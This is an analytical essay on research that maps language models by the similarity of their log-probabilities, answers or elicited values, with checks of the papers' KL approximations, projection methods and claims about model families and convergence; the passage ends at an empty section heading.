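### From log-probabilities to KL divergence

A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) in a passage, given the tokens before it. The sum of the logarithms of these probabilities is the passage's log-probability, written ℓᵢ(x) for model i and passage x. The log-likelihood vector of model i lists ℓᵢ(x) for all N passages.

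To compare two models, let r(x) = ℓᵢ(x) − ℓⱼ(x). The KL divergence is the average of r over texts that model i itself would write:

KL(pᵢ, pⱼ) = average of r(x), for x drawn from pᵢ

Computing this directly would mean generating text with every model and scoring it with every other. The paper avoids this by using the variance of r over existing texts:

2 · KL(pᵢ, pⱼ) ≈ variance of r(x), for x drawn from p₀

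Here p₀ is the distribution that produced the passages. The paper proves the approximation with the theory of exponential families, but a shorter argument gives the same result. Since pⱼ(x) = pᵢ(x) · e^(−r(x)) and the probabilities of all texts under model j add up to 1, the average of e^(−r) over texts from model i must be 1. If r is small, e^(−r) is close to 1 − r + r²/2, so the average of r must be about half the average of r². The average of r is the KL divergence, so twice the KL divergence is about the average of r².

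The variance of r is the average of r² minus the square of the average of r. The second term is negligible because the average of r is itself as small as r². If both models are close to p₀, averaging over texts from p₀ instead of model i also makes little difference.

Double centering first subtracts each model's average log-probability, ℓ̄ᵢ, from that model's vector. The mean squared difference between two vectors then equals the variance of r over the passages. The second step subtracts each passage's average over all models, which shifts every vector by the same amount and so changes no distances. The squared distance between two double-centered vectors q, divided by N, is therefore approximately twice the KL divergence.

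For example, suppose model i's log-probabilities exceed model j's by 1, 3 and 5 on three passages. The variance of these differences is 2.67, so the estimated KL divergence is 1.33.

### How far to trust the KL values

The argument holds only when r is small, and for many pairs it isn't. Codegemma-2b and its nearest neighbor have a KL divergence of 1,655, which implies a variance of 3,310, so r typically differs from its average by about 58. The approximation of e^(−r) is already inaccurate at much smaller differences. The paper acknowledges that accuracy falls when models are far from the distribution of the texts, but says the vectors should remain useful as descriptions of the models.

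Support for the larger values therefore has to come from experiments. One test compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version. Distances computed from the tokens of a single passage correlated at 0.893 with KL divergences calculated from the models' full token probabilities. Another test used 287 models that tokenize text the same way. Their passage-level distances correlated at 0.904 with an estimate built from tokens, but the two measures are not independent because both came from the same models' probabilities on the same passages.

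High correlations show that larger distances go with larger divergences, but the values themselves could still be wrong. The paper's KL figures are therefore safer to read as distances in the full space than as exact divergences.

The researchers also tested models whose arrangement they knew in advance. They blended the weights of Llama 2 7B, its chat version and Vicuna 7B in different proportions to make 36 models that form a regular grid in weight space. In a PCA map of the models' log-likelihood vectors, the grid was bent but still continuous. Small changes in weights therefore produced small changes in position, at least among closely related models.

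### The average that the map leaves in

The main map does not use the double-centered vectors. The researchers ran t-SNE, at perplexity 30, on the original log-likelihood vectors, whose distances contain an extra term:

‖ℓᵢ − ℓⱼ‖² / N = ‖qᵢ − qⱼ‖² / N + (ℓ̄ᵢ − ℓ̄ⱼ)²

In the example with differences of 1, 3 and 5, the left side is 11.67. Only 2.67 comes from the variance, and the other 9 comes from the difference in averages.

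The paper describes the average as a "height" and the centered vector as a horizontal position. But a t-SNE map has no height axis, so a reader can't tell whether the averages or the centered vectors separate two models.

The extra term can be very large. The paper's model list includes two 2-billion-parameter Gemma models with the same creation date and average log-probabilities of −581 and −887. The difference between these averages adds about 93,000 to the left side of the formula, as much as a KL divergence of 46,600 would.

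Averages can also reflect a model's training data. Models trained on the Pile tend to assign higher probabilities to these passages than one would expect from their benchmark scores. Centering would remove this effect if training raised the log-probability of every passage equally, but it would not remove an increase limited to passages that a model had memorized.

In *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) analyze the difference between the two kinds of vectors. They prove that the extra term hardly matters when all models are close to p₀ but can change the distances when they are not. They leave a comparison on real models to future work.

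An appendix to the 2025 paper redraws the maps from double-centered vectors, but the text reports no differences from the main maps. In the underlying data, centering brings models with different averages closer together and leaves models with equal averages the same distance apart. This can change which models are nearest to each other, and t-SNE may then draw different neighborhoods.

Centering may not remove the pattern of high and low average log-probabilities from the map. The researchers could predict a model's average log-probability from its centered vector with a correlation of 0.994, so models with similar averages tend to have similar centered vectors.

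### Results that don't need the map

The researchers predicted benchmark scores from the centered vectors with all 10,000 values. For 996 models with complete scores, they fitted a ridge regression, a linear regression that discourages large weights. They trained it on four-fifths of the models and predicted scores for the remaining fifth, repeating this until every model had a prediction. Averaged over five random splits, the predictions had a correlation of 0.976 with the models' mean scores on six benchmarks. For single benchmarks, the correlations ranged from 0.935 for GSM8K, a school mathematics test, to 0.972 for ARC, a science test.

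These figures may be too optimistic for a model from a new family because, as the paper warns, a fine-tuned model can be in the test group while a near-copy of it is in the training group. Keeping each family entirely in one group would be a stricter test.

In the full space, the double-centered vectors need 42 dimensions to capture 90% of their variation and 82 to capture 95%, so no plane can capture even 90% of it. This is a bigger problem for distances between regions than for neighborhoods.

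Tables of nearest neighbors give the most direct evidence about model families. For deepseek-llm-7b-base, the six nearest of the other 1,017 models are all from DeepSeek, at KL divergences of 131 to 585. The seventh is a Mistral model at 914. Most of the nearest neighbors of Llama 2 13B and OPT 6.7B have names that identify them as versions of the respective model.

### Patterns read off the plot

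Other findings in the paper come from coloring the points on the map. Models of the same type, such as Llama 2, Mistral or Gemma, form distinct regions. Nearby models tend to have similar benchmark scores. Models trained on the Pile appear in the same parts of the map as models whose average log-probability is high relative to their benchmark scores.

Some of this agreement results from how the map is made. One version colors each model by its "primary text category", the kind of text on which its log-probabilities are highest relative to the other models. The same log-probabilities determine the positions, so models with similar vectors tend to have similar colors and similar positions. Coloring by average log-probability has the same problem. Benchmark scores and training data are separate information, so their agreement with the map is more informative.

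Researchers could test each of these patterns without a map. For the Pile, they could compare the gap between average log-probability and benchmark score in models trained on it with the gap in other models. For model types, they could count how many of each model's ten nearest neighbors share its label. The labels are imperfect because many were inferred from tags, names and dates, and 217 Llama models have no version label.

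### Are the code models really alike?

The paper makes two claims about distance on the map that can be checked against its own tables. It says that models with similar distributions appear closer together and models with more distinct ones appear farther apart. It also says that code models occupy a relatively compact region, which it takes as a sign of notable similarity between them. The first four rows below are the examples it names. The values are KL divergences.

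| Model | Purpose | Nearest neighbor | Tenth nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| codegemma-2b | code | 1,655 | 3,282 |
| starcoder2-7b | code | 770 | 2,184 |
| deepseek-coder-1.3b-base | code | 411 | 2,115 |
| CodeLlama-7b-Instruct | code | 48 | 260 |
| gemma-7b | general | 248 | 845 |
| deepseek-llm-7b-base | general | 131 | 1,158 |
| vicuna-13b-v1.3 | general | 195 | 238 |
| Llama 3 8B | general | 0.003 | 222 |

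The KL divergence between codegemma-2b and its nearest neighbor is 7.4 times that between Llama 3 8B and its tenth-nearest neighbor. KL divergence corresponds to squared distance, so the ratio of distances is 2.7. The table uses centered vectors, which leave out an average term that the data behind the main map includes. Including that term can only lengthen distances, so codegemma-2b is at least as far from its nearest neighbor in that data as in the table.

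A map that preserved distances would show a wide empty space around codegemma-2b. Because t-SNE evens out density, a compact region on its map can be sparse in the full space. The paper's first statement is accurate for the vectors, but only the first half of that statement can be expected to hold, approximately, on a t-SNE map.

The models' neighbors support the grouping of code models. All ten neighbors of codegemma-2b are code models, from several developers, and so are all ten neighbors of deepseek-coder-1.3b-base. Eight of the ten neighbors of starcoder2-7b are code models, and the other two specialize in mathematics.

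One exception is codegemma-7b, which is among the ten nearest neighbors of the general model gemma-7b, at a distance of 596. It is at least 3,282 from the smaller codegemma-2b, because it isn't among that model's ten nearest neighbors, and the tenth is 3,282 away.

A model's distance to its nearest neighbor also depends on how many near-copies of it the panel contains. Llama 3 8B has many, and codegemma-2b may have none. Comparing models across families reduces this effect. The nearest model from another developer is 798 away from deepseek-coder-1.3b-base, 1,606 from starcoder2-7b and 1,655 from codegemma-2b. Among the general models, gemma-7b is 815 from a Llama 3 model, and deepseek-llm-7b-base is 914 from the Mistral model.

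In these few cases, code models from different developers don't appear to be closer together than general models from different developers. Code models resemble one another more than they resemble most other models, but they don't form a compact group in the full space. Only 16% of the texts come from GitHub and StackExchange, a programming-heavy question site, so much of the distance between code models may reflect how they handle text unrelated to code.

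### From single texts to prompts and responses

People mostly use language models by giving them a prompt, but the first map doesn't account for prompts. Oyama and colleagues therefore also measure log p(y|x), the log-probability that a model assigns to a fixed response y after a prompt x. They use 10,000 prompt-response pairs from Tulu 3, a public dataset for training models to follow instructions. The same derivation applies, so the distance between two models now approximates the KL divergence between their responses, averaged over the prompts.

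The resulting t-SNE map covers 552 models with up to 70 billion parameters each, and again uses uncentered vectors. Families such as Qwen, Mistral and Llama form coherent regions, and neighbors tend to have similar benchmark scores. This time the researchers warn readers to interpret closeness and clusters in two dimensions cautiously, because the projections don't fully preserve the original geometry.

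The researchers also tested the distances against KL divergences estimated from generated text. Eight models each answered 10,000 prompts, and the researchers calculated how much more probable each answer was under the model that wrote it than under each of the others. The rankings of these estimates and the distances agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.94. In a second test with 24 models and 1,000 prompts, the correlation was 0.83.

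The eight-model test is better evidence than the earlier tests because it follows the definition of KL divergence. But the researchers built its vectors from the models' own answers, not from the Tulu 3 responses they used for the map. The test therefore supports the formula more directly than it supports the distances behind the map.

Adding prompts made little difference to the prediction of benchmark scores. On 438 models, the average correlation over five benchmarks was 0.901 with prompts and 0.884 without. The main advantage of the new vectors is that researchers can change the prompt and measure how the model's vector changes.

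A second kind of map is meant to isolate the effect of the prompt. For each response, the researchers subtract its log-probability with an empty prompt from its log-probability with the real one. They report that these maps sometimes place models trained on the same data closer together. A small table, which doesn't rely on the map, also supports a link between training data and the effect of the prompt. In three pairs of models, further training on Tulu 3 data increased the average effect of the prompt on Tulu 3 responses and reduced it on responses from another dataset, Infinity-Instruct. In a fourth pair, training on Infinity-Instruct did the opposite, but the increase was only 0.4, on an average of about 47.

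### Why the prompt-shift figure had to show shifts

Oyama and colleagues changed each prompt by adding "Let's think step by step", repeating the whole prompt, or doing both. The responses stayed the same, so any change in a model's vector came from the prompt. The researchers call this change a prompt shift.

If the effects of the two edits add up, then for each model

shift from both edits ≈ shift from the added phrase + shift from the repetition

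Their figure appears to show this, since each model's four positions move in a similar pattern. To draw it, they averaged the shift caused by the phrase over all models, did the same for the repetition, and projected every vector onto the plane that contains both averages. PCA only chose the axes within that plane.

The plane therefore shows the two average shifts at full length, even if they are small compared with the differences between models that it leaves out. The figure shows the direction of the shifts but not whether they are an important part of the models' behavior.

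The plane can also hide the fact that the two edits' effects are not additive. Suppose the phrase moves models one unit in a first direction and the repetition moves them one unit in a second. If both edits together moved them one unit in each of those directions and five units in a third, the effects would look perfectly additive in the figure because it omits the third direction.

### Do the shifts really add up?

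To test the addition in the full space, the researchers measured the distance between each model's predicted and actual vectors after both edits. They divided this distance by the distance from the actual vector to the average of all models' original vectors. The median error was 0.062 and the mean was 0.081. With centered vectors, the median was 0.074 and the mean was 0.095.

These errors are small partly because the divisor includes the model's distance from the average before any edit. If a model starts 10 units from the average and both edits together move it 1 unit at a right angle to that direction, predicting no movement would give an error of only 0.10. Dividing by the length of the shift would be a stricter test.

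A second test compared the changes directly, but used only each model's average log-probability. The sum of the changes from the separate edits had a correlation of 0.987 with the change from making both edits together. Repeating the tests with 100 models and 5,000 pairs from each of three datasets gave similar results, with median errors of 0.061 to 0.083 and correlations of 0.975 to 0.986.

Benchmark scores provide evidence from outside the vectors. For 485 models, the researchers added the changes in score from the two separate edits and compared the sum with the change from making both edits together. The correlations ranged from 0.837 to 0.923 on five benchmarks. They may be somewhat inflated, because each model's changes are all measured from the same original score. If that score is unusually low, every change looks larger.

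The researchers also added the separate shifts to predict a model's vector after both edits, then used that vector to predict its scores. The predicted scores correlated with the actual scores at 0.819 to 0.913 on four benchmarks, but at 0.418 on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science. The high correlations could come largely from predicting which models are good in general. When the researchers used measured vectors to predict how much an edit would change a score, the correlations were lower, from 0.25 to 0.73.

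Together, the numerical tests make approximate addition plausible for these two edits. The researchers leave open whether it holds for other changes to a prompt.

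## Do maps of commercial models show developer families and convergence?

Log-likelihood maps require text probabilities, which developers of commercial models seldom reveal, so researchers have to compare the models' answers instead. Qiao and colleagues did this for 32 mostly closed models from six families. The distances between answers show clear developer families, though recent models from different developers often resemble one another. The distances also shrink with later release dates, but a single model from 2019 may account for much of that trend.

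### From 10,000 prompts to a map

The prompts come from 13 public benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, reading, mathematics and programming. Each model gave one answer to each prompt, and the researchers computed three distance matrices from the encoded answers.

Each entry in the main matrix is the average distance between two models' answers to the same prompt. A PCA-compressed version reduces each pair's list of 10,000 distances to one score, along the direction in which these lists vary most. The Gromov-Wasserstein distance ignores which answer belongs to which prompt. It is computed by searching for the matching of answers that best aligns the distances among one model's answers with those among the other's. This takes a lot of computation, so the researchers used only 256 prompts for it.

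They drew maps with metric MDS, t-SNE (perplexity 5) and UMAP (n_neighbors 5, min_dist 0.1), using seed 0 for all three. The paper's main map is the MDS one.

Low perplexity settings suit small families. At perplexity 5, t-SNE must assign at least 9% of a Gemini model's affinity to other families, compared with more than a quarter at perplexity 10. However, low settings can turn noise into clumps.

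### Do models resemble their siblings?

In the main matrix, 21 of the 32 models have a nearest neighbor from their own family. To judge that number, suppose each model's nearest neighbor were a random pick from the other 31. The panel has eight Claude models, four Gemini models, and five each from GPT, Qwen, Llama and Mistral. A Claude model would then match its family with probability 7/31, a Gemini model with probability 3/31, and any other model with probability 4/31. The expected number of matches is

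(8 × 7 + 4 × 3 + 20 × 4) / 31 = 148 / 31 ≈ 4.8

The actual count is more than four times the expected number. It falls to 17 with the PCA-compressed distance and 14 with the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, but even 14 is about three times the expected number.

Release dates could explain part of the excess, because models in the same family often come out close together. All eight Claude models date from May 22, 2025 or later, but only nine of the other 24 models do. If each nearest neighbor were picked at random from the models on the same side of that date, the expected count would be 7.4. The observed count still exceeds this stricter baseline, but by a smaller margin.

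Under the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, 18 of the 32 models have their nearest neighbor in another family. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, pairs with Qwen 3.7 Max, and a Claude Opus model pairs with GPT-5.2. The claim in the paper's abstract that families form coherent clusters under all three distances is therefore too strong for this one.

Recent models from different developers also group together in the dendrogram, a tree diagram. The researchers built it from the main matrix by repeatedly merging the two groups with the smallest average distance between them. In the diagram, gpt-2 and qwen-2.5-72b-instruct split off from the rest first, and several of the remaining clusters contain models from more than one developer. A map that shows recent models from different developers side by side may therefore be accurate, but a reader needs the matrix to confirm that any particular pair is close.

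### Where each method can put gpt-2

Distances in the panel range from 6.8 to 111.8, which is too wide a range for any method to show well on one page. The closest pair is gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-4.1-mini, while gpt-2 is an average of 88.5 from the other models.

Metric MDS gives large distances more weight because it squares the errors. Drawing gpt-2 10% too close to a model 88.5 away adds 78 to the stress, while drawing the closest pair at the same point adds only 46. The MDS map should therefore correctly show gpt-2 as remote, as the published one does, but it is less reliable for judging which of two recent models is closer to a third.

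Because t-SNE limits how far an outlier can sit from the other points, it can draw gpt-2 near models whose answers are very different.

UMAP links even an outlier to its nearest neighbor at full weight, so it pulls gpt-2 toward that neighbor as strongly as it pulls together two models from the same family.

### Is the structure stable across projections?

Qiao and colleagues write that the main structure is stable across MDS, t-SNE and UMAP. They support this with a figure of the t-SNE and UMAP maps, which readers can compare by eye with the MDS map. They report no stress value for the MDS map, no trustworthiness score (which falls when a map shows false neighbors), and no runs with other seeds.

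The visual agreement is some evidence for family groups, because groups that appear under three different layout rules are unlikely to be a quirk of one rule. But t-SNE and UMAP are both designed to keep near neighbors together, and the matrix shows that most models' nearest neighbor is a sibling. Both methods should therefore draw some family groups, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond the count of 21.

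The agreement is even weaker evidence about how the families are arranged. The researchers used scikit-learn, a standard software library that cannot start t-SNE from PCA when the input is a distance matrix. Unless they supplied starting positions, t-SNE began from random ones, and a different random seed could have put the families in different places.

*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), which maps how models represent emotions internally, chose n_neighbors separately for each UMAP map. It tried every value from 3 to 12 and kept the one with the highest trustworthiness relative to the distance matrix.

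*What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) presents UMAP maps in which each point is one output, colored by model family. To test whether the maps depended on the text encoder, the researchers switched encoders, but they also raised n_neighbors from 5 to 8 "to improve visual comparability". Because they changed this setting to make the maps easier to compare, the agreement between the maps is weaker evidence that the results don't depend on the encoder.

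### Checks on the distances themselves

The evidence from the full matrices is much stronger. The main encoder comes from Qwen, which is also one of the six families, so it might have encoded Qwen models' answers differently. To check this, Qiao and colleagues encoded all the answers again with three encoders from organizations that have no model in the panel. Each new encoder's ranking of the 496 model pairs by distance had a rank correlation of 0.92 to 0.93 with the original. Depending on the encoder, 19 to 22 models had a nearest neighbor from their own family. The same two models, gpt-2 and qwen-2.5-72b-instruct, were outliers with all four encoders.

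The three new encoders agreed with one another even more closely, at 0.99. This suggests that the Qwen encoder has some peculiarities, but they don't change the main findings.

In another check, the researchers kept a separate list of numbers for each token instead of averaging the lists over the answer. For each prompt, they measured how much the collections of tokens in two models' answers differed, then averaged over the prompts. These distances had a rank correlation of 0.98 with those in the main matrix, and 28 of the 32 models kept the same nearest neighbor.

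These checks show that the result does not depend on how the researchers encoded the answers. But they all reuse the same 320,000 answers, so they can't show whether a second set would give the same distances.

### What one answer per prompt adds

Sampling noise affects these distances too. Let Z and Z′ be two models' encoded answers to the same prompt, and μ and μ′ the averages of their answers over many attempts. Then

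average of ‖Z − Z′‖ ≤ ‖μ − μ′‖ + average of ‖Z − μ‖ + average of ‖Z′ − μ′‖

The last two terms are the generation noise of the two models. This noise increases the typical distance on every prompt, so using 10,000 prompts gives a precise estimate of the left side but does not remove the noise.

Suppose each model's answers typically land 5 units from its own average, in unrelated directions. Two models with identical averages would then appear about √(25 + 25) = 7.1 units apart, and two whose averages are 10 units apart would appear about 12.2 units apart. Noise therefore adds most to the smallest distances, which determine nearest neighbors.

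The distance of 6.8 between gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-4.1-mini includes the variation between each model's own attempts, so these two models can't vary much. Other models may vary more. The researchers acknowledge that this variation contributes to their distances, but they don't measure how much.

### Are the models converging?

The main MDS map's design encourages readers to see convergence. Later releases appear in darker shades, and rings surround the average position of the six families' latest models. In companion plots, arrows run from each family's oldest model to its newest.

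Centering the rings on the latest models makes those models look central even if there is no trend. If all 32 positions were drawn at random from the same distribution, the six latest models would typically be about 15% closer to the center than the others, because their positions determine the center.

To test for convergence without using the map, Qiao and colleagues averaged each model's distances to all models from other families, then correlated these averages with release dates. The correlation was −0.52, so later models tend to be closer to other developers' models. With the other three encoders, it ranged from −0.52 to −0.55. A correlation this strong would rarely arise by chance among 32 unrelated points (p ≤ 0.0011).

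But gpt-2 has a large influence on this result. It came out in February 2019, almost four years before the next-oldest model, and accounts for more than two-thirds of the variance in release dates. It also has the largest average distance from the other models. If the remaining 31 models all had the same average distance to other families, gpt-2 alone would produce a correlation of −0.84.

Real variation among the other models would weaken that figure, so a correlation of −0.52 does not by itself show that recent models are converging. The reported p-value matches a fit that includes gpt-2, and the paper gives no result without it. Repeating the test with other encoders doesn't solve the problem, since gpt-2 is an outlier under all of them. A simple test would be to refit the trend to the other 31 models, probably also leaving out qwen-2.5-72b-instruct, the other outlier and the eighth-oldest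 model in the panel.

Even a trend that passed this test would have several possible explanations. Nearly all the prompts come from benchmarks with correct answers, so models may become more alike partly because they make fewer mistakes. Newer models might also vary less from one attempt to the next, which would shorten the measured distances even if their average answers stayed equally far apart.

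The researchers also found that several recent reasoning models, including GPT-5.2, vary their answers less across prompts than some earlier models do. A map with one point per model can't show this variation within a model's answers.

### Does a family tree fit the distances?

If models descend from one another, a tree may represent them better than a plane. Qiao and colleagues tested this with the four-point condition. Four models a, b, c and d can form two pairs in three ways, which gives three sums:

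D(a, b) + D(c, d), D(a, c) + D(b, d), D(a, d) + D(b, c)

When the distances are path lengths along a tree, the two largest sums are equal. The defect is half the difference between them, so it is zero for a perfect tree. In the six-model example, A1, A2, B1 and B2 give sums of 2, 4 and 4, so the defect is zero.

For the 32 models, the average defect was 1.5% of the largest distance in the matrix, or about 1.7 units. The largest defect was 12.5%, or about 14 units, which is twice the distance between the closest pair of models. A tree therefore fits most groups of four models well but some badly.

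The low average is weaker evidence of ancestry than it may seem. Four models equally far apart would have a defect of zero, because all three sums are equal. Points in many dimensions tend to be nearly equidistant, so unrelated models could have low defects. The defects also look smaller because they are divided by the largest distance, which probably involves gpt-2. Running the same test on random points with a similar spread would show what average to expect without ancestry. The researchers say that the result does not establish a particular evolutionary mechanism.

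### PhyloLM's trees

Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, use trees instead of a two-dimensional projection. They gave 111 open and 45 closed models the beginnings of texts about mathematics or code and compared the first four characters of the continuations. Let P₁(a|g) be the share of model 1's continuations of beginning g that start with the characters a. The similarity between two models is

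S = Σ P₁(a|g) · P₂(a|g) / √(Σ P₁(a|g)² · Σ P₂(a|g)²)

where the sums run over all beginnings and continuations. The distance is −log S. An algorithm called neighbor joining then builds a tree in which the path between two models approximates their distance.

Noise can dominate this distance when each model makes few attempts per text. Suppose two identical models each choose evenly among ten continuations of every text. With one attempt per text, they match 10% of the time, so S is 0.1 and the distance is 2.3, although the true distance is zero. With the 32 attempts that Yax and colleagues chose, the distance falls to about 0.25. They warn that too few attempts make all models look different.

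The researchers tested the method on five models whose descent from Mistral 7B is public. The tree built from the mathematics texts matched the known history. The one built from code had the correct branches but the wrong root, so they drew their larger trees without roots. These trees still place every model at the tip of a branch, even when its descendants are also in the panel.

On the larger trees, Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Bloom models form clear groups, while OPT, Pythia, Falcon and GPT-3 models are more mixed. Among commercial chat models, Google's PaLM and Gemini share a branch and Claude has its own. But chat services add their own text to each prompt, so a shared branch may partly reflect a shared interface. Yax and colleagues therefore keep most chat models on a separate tree. They call the trees "just a visualisation tool" and refer readers to the similarity matrix for more detail.

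### What LLM DNA reads from its t-SNE map

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DNA*, drew a t-SNE map of 305 openly available models. For each model, they encoded one answer to each of 600 prompts, joined the encodings into one long list, and reduced that list to 128 numbers with a random projection that approximately preserves distances. Neither the map's caption nor the paper's list of settings gives the t-SNE perplexity.

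The researchers write that models from the same organization and family "cluster tightly" on the map, and that this confirms the method can detect relationships. As on any t-SNE map, tight clusters are weak evidence that the models are close in the full space.

A test on the 128-number profiles is better evidence. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish 83 pairs of models with a documented relationship from 83 random pairs. On pairs it had not seen, the classifier scored 0.979 to 0.992, depending on the text encoder, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Random pairs are often easy to recognize as unrelated, and the score fell to between 0.926 and 0.960 when all the models used the same tokenizer.

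Wu and colleagues also ran a check that the 32-model study lacks. They profiled the models on two separate sets of 200 prompts, with new answers for each, and compared the distances between models across the two sets. The correlation was 0.78, so much of the structure persists when both prompts and answers change, but individual distances can differ considerably.

Noise may affect another of their results. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct further on mathematics problems and measured how far its profile moved. Training on ten problems moved it by 0.69, and training on 10,000 moved it by only 0.80. They conclude that the profile shifts sharply after very little training. But by default they generate answers with some randomness, so two profiles of the unchanged model would probably differ too. Without a measurement of that difference, it is unclear how much of the 0.69 comes from training.

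The paper also uses the map to infer the ancestry of two models, vicuna-7b-v1.1 and orca-2-13b, whose documentation says only that they come from Llama. Vicuna appears among base Llama models and Orca among Llama chat models, and the researchers take this as a sign that Vicuna was built on a base model and Orca on a chat model. However, the model list in *PhyloLM* gives Llama 2 7B, not its chat version, as the parent of the smaller Orca 2 7B. If the larger Orca was also built on a base model, its position among the chat models reflects similar behavior rather than ancestry.

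The paper's two drawings also show this pair differently. The t-SNE map puts Vicuna and Orca in separate clusters, but the researchers write that their neighbor-joining tree groups the two tightly. Both drawings use the same profiles, so each model's distances to the various Llama versions would be a better guide to its likely parent than either drawing.

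## What do maps of models' values and answers show about convergence?

Maps of values and answers suggest that many models share broad tendencies, such as left-leaning policy preferences or a habit of comparing time to a river. But the maps are weak evidence of convergence, because models that appear close together may still differ in directions the maps leave out. Comparisons in the full space are better evidence, and they support some published conclusions more than others.

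### From choices to utilities

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues usually asked a model to choose between the same two outcomes ten times. They assume that the model's utility for an outcome x varies from one choice to the next around an average μ(x), with variance σ²(x). The probability that the model prefers x to y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x's average utility is 1 higher than y's and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time. A program searches for the averages and variances that best match the observed choices.

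When models have no clear preference, they often pick the same answer letter whichever outcome it stands for. GPT-4o tends to pick "A", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". Presenting each pair in both orders turns this habit into a 50–50 split, which the researchers interpret as indifference. In support, they report that averaging over both orders made the fitted utilities better at predicting choices not used in the fitting.

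### Models beside simulated politicians

For their political map, Mazeika and colleagues elicited utilities for 150 US policy proposals, such as abolishing the federal death penalty. For comparison, they added more than 30 political entities, including individual politicians and party averages. Llama 3.3 70B answered on behalf of all these entities, following instructions such as "You are Joe Biden."

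The researchers ran PCA on the models' and politicians' utilities together and plotted some of the results. The first axis separates left from right, and the language models are close together. They conclude that most current models have "highly clustered political values". They also trained one model to match a simulated citizens' assembly and report that its political bias was visibly lower on the map.

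Neither the caption nor the accompanying discussion gives the share of variance that the two axes capture, though the caption does note that the axes have no predefined meaning. The politicians' positions also depend on one model's simulation of US politics. In that simulation, the utilities of Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.13 for Sanders and Donald Trump. If the simulation exaggerates political differences, the language models will look more tightly clustered than they would beside real politicians.

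### How reference points determine the axes

Adding politicians to a PCA can hide differences between models. Suppose a map includes four politicians and two models with these coordinates in the full space:

| | First axis | Second axis | Third axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politician 1 | −10 | −5 | 0 |
| Politician 2 | −10 | 5 | 0 |
| Politician 3 | 10 | −5 | 0 |
| Politician 4 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Model X | 0 | 0 | 3 |
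| Model Y | 0 | 0 | −3 |

The squared coordinates add up to 400 on the first axis, 100 on the second and 18 on the third. PCA therefore keeps the first two axes, which hold 500/518, or 96.5%, of the variance. Models X and Y are 6 apart, but the map puts them at the same point. With seven politicians at each corner instead of one, the map would hold 99.5% of the variance and still put both models at the same point. A PCA of the two models alone would show them 6 apart.

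Reference points still provide a useful scale. The map by Mazeika and colleagues suggests that the models differ little from one another along the directions that most separate the simulated politicians. It can't show whether the models differ in other ways, but the distances between their full lists of 150 utilities would.

### Do more capable models have more similar utilities?

Mazeika and colleagues' main evidence for convergence comes from utilities they elicited from 23 models for 500 outcomes of many kinds, not from the political map. They compared each pair of models by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of utilities are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated. Similarity was higher among models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

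They also compared each model with the four models closest to it in MMLU score. For each outcome, they calculated the standard deviation of the utilities in this group, then averaged over the outcomes. This average fell as MMLU scores rose. Both measures use the full lists of utilities, so projection can't have created the trend. The researchers suggest that the models converge because their training data overlap.

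Measurement error could also produce such a trend. The paper shows that less capable models choose less consistently, so their fitted utilities probably contain more error. If R₁ and R₂ are the shares of variance in two models' utilities that don't come from error, then

measured correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ · R₂)

Two models with a true correlation of 0.9 would have a measured correlation of 0.45 if half the variance in each model's measured utilities were error, but 0.86 if only 5% were. If error falls as capability rises, measured similarity could therefore increase even if the underlying values stayed equally alike. Eliciting each model's utilities twice would show how large the error is.

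The choice of outcomes also matters. The paper's examples include an asteroid devastating Earth and global poverty falling by 10%. Models that understand such outcomes better may agree more about them without agreeing on contested questions. Repeating both measures on the 150 policy proposals would test political convergence more directly.

The researchers tested whether GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini kept the same utilities when the question's language, punctuation, phrasing or option labels changed, or when the question came after a long software task. They report high correlations, but the baseline they use, randomly generated utilities, is easy to beat. If the utilities of two different models had a correlation of 0.9, the same correlation between two wordings for one model would mean that wording affects utilities as much as the choice of model does.

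### When only the models determine the axes

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, instead emphasize differences between models. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in whichever of the six official United Nations languages each model supported. Each model then rated, in a new conversation, how favorable its own description was.

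GPT-4 assigned the figures tags for political positions, such as support for environmental protection, based on their English Wikipedia summaries. Averaging the ratings of figures with the same tag produced a profile of 61 numbers for each combination of model and language. The first two PCA axes capture 54.7% and 11.3% of the variance in these profiles, so the map leaves out about a third. The first axis runs roughly from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism. Google's Gemini is far to the left, and Jais and Silma, two models built for Arabic speakers, are at the extreme right.

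This result doesn't necessarily contradict the tight cluster in *Utility Engineering*, even though both studies include versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok. In this study, the models rate the politicians, who aren't themselves points in the PCA. The axes therefore show the largest differences among the models' ratings, however small those may be compared with disagreements between politicians.

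Buyl and colleagues also tested differences between models directly on the tags. In English, Gemini was significantly more favorable than xAI's Grok to figures associated with progressive values, while Grok was more favorable to those associated with national sovereignty and centralized authority. This difference doesn't depend on the projection. But they chose Gemini and Grok for being at opposite ends of the map, so the gap is probably larger than is typical among US models.

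The paper's comparison of regions is harder to interpret because it mixes the effects of region and language. According to its list of supported languages, half of the model-language combinations from Arab countries use Arabic, compared with about one in eight from Western countries. All 19 models support English, so comparing regions in English alone would remove this problem.

The language of the prompt matters. The researchers found that differences between regions generally followed the same pattern as differences between their main languages, but they did not try to identify the causes. In *It's the humans, not the data*, Bladon and a co-author (2026) attribute geopolitical bias to post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and find that the language of the prompt amplifies it.

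### Models on a map of countries

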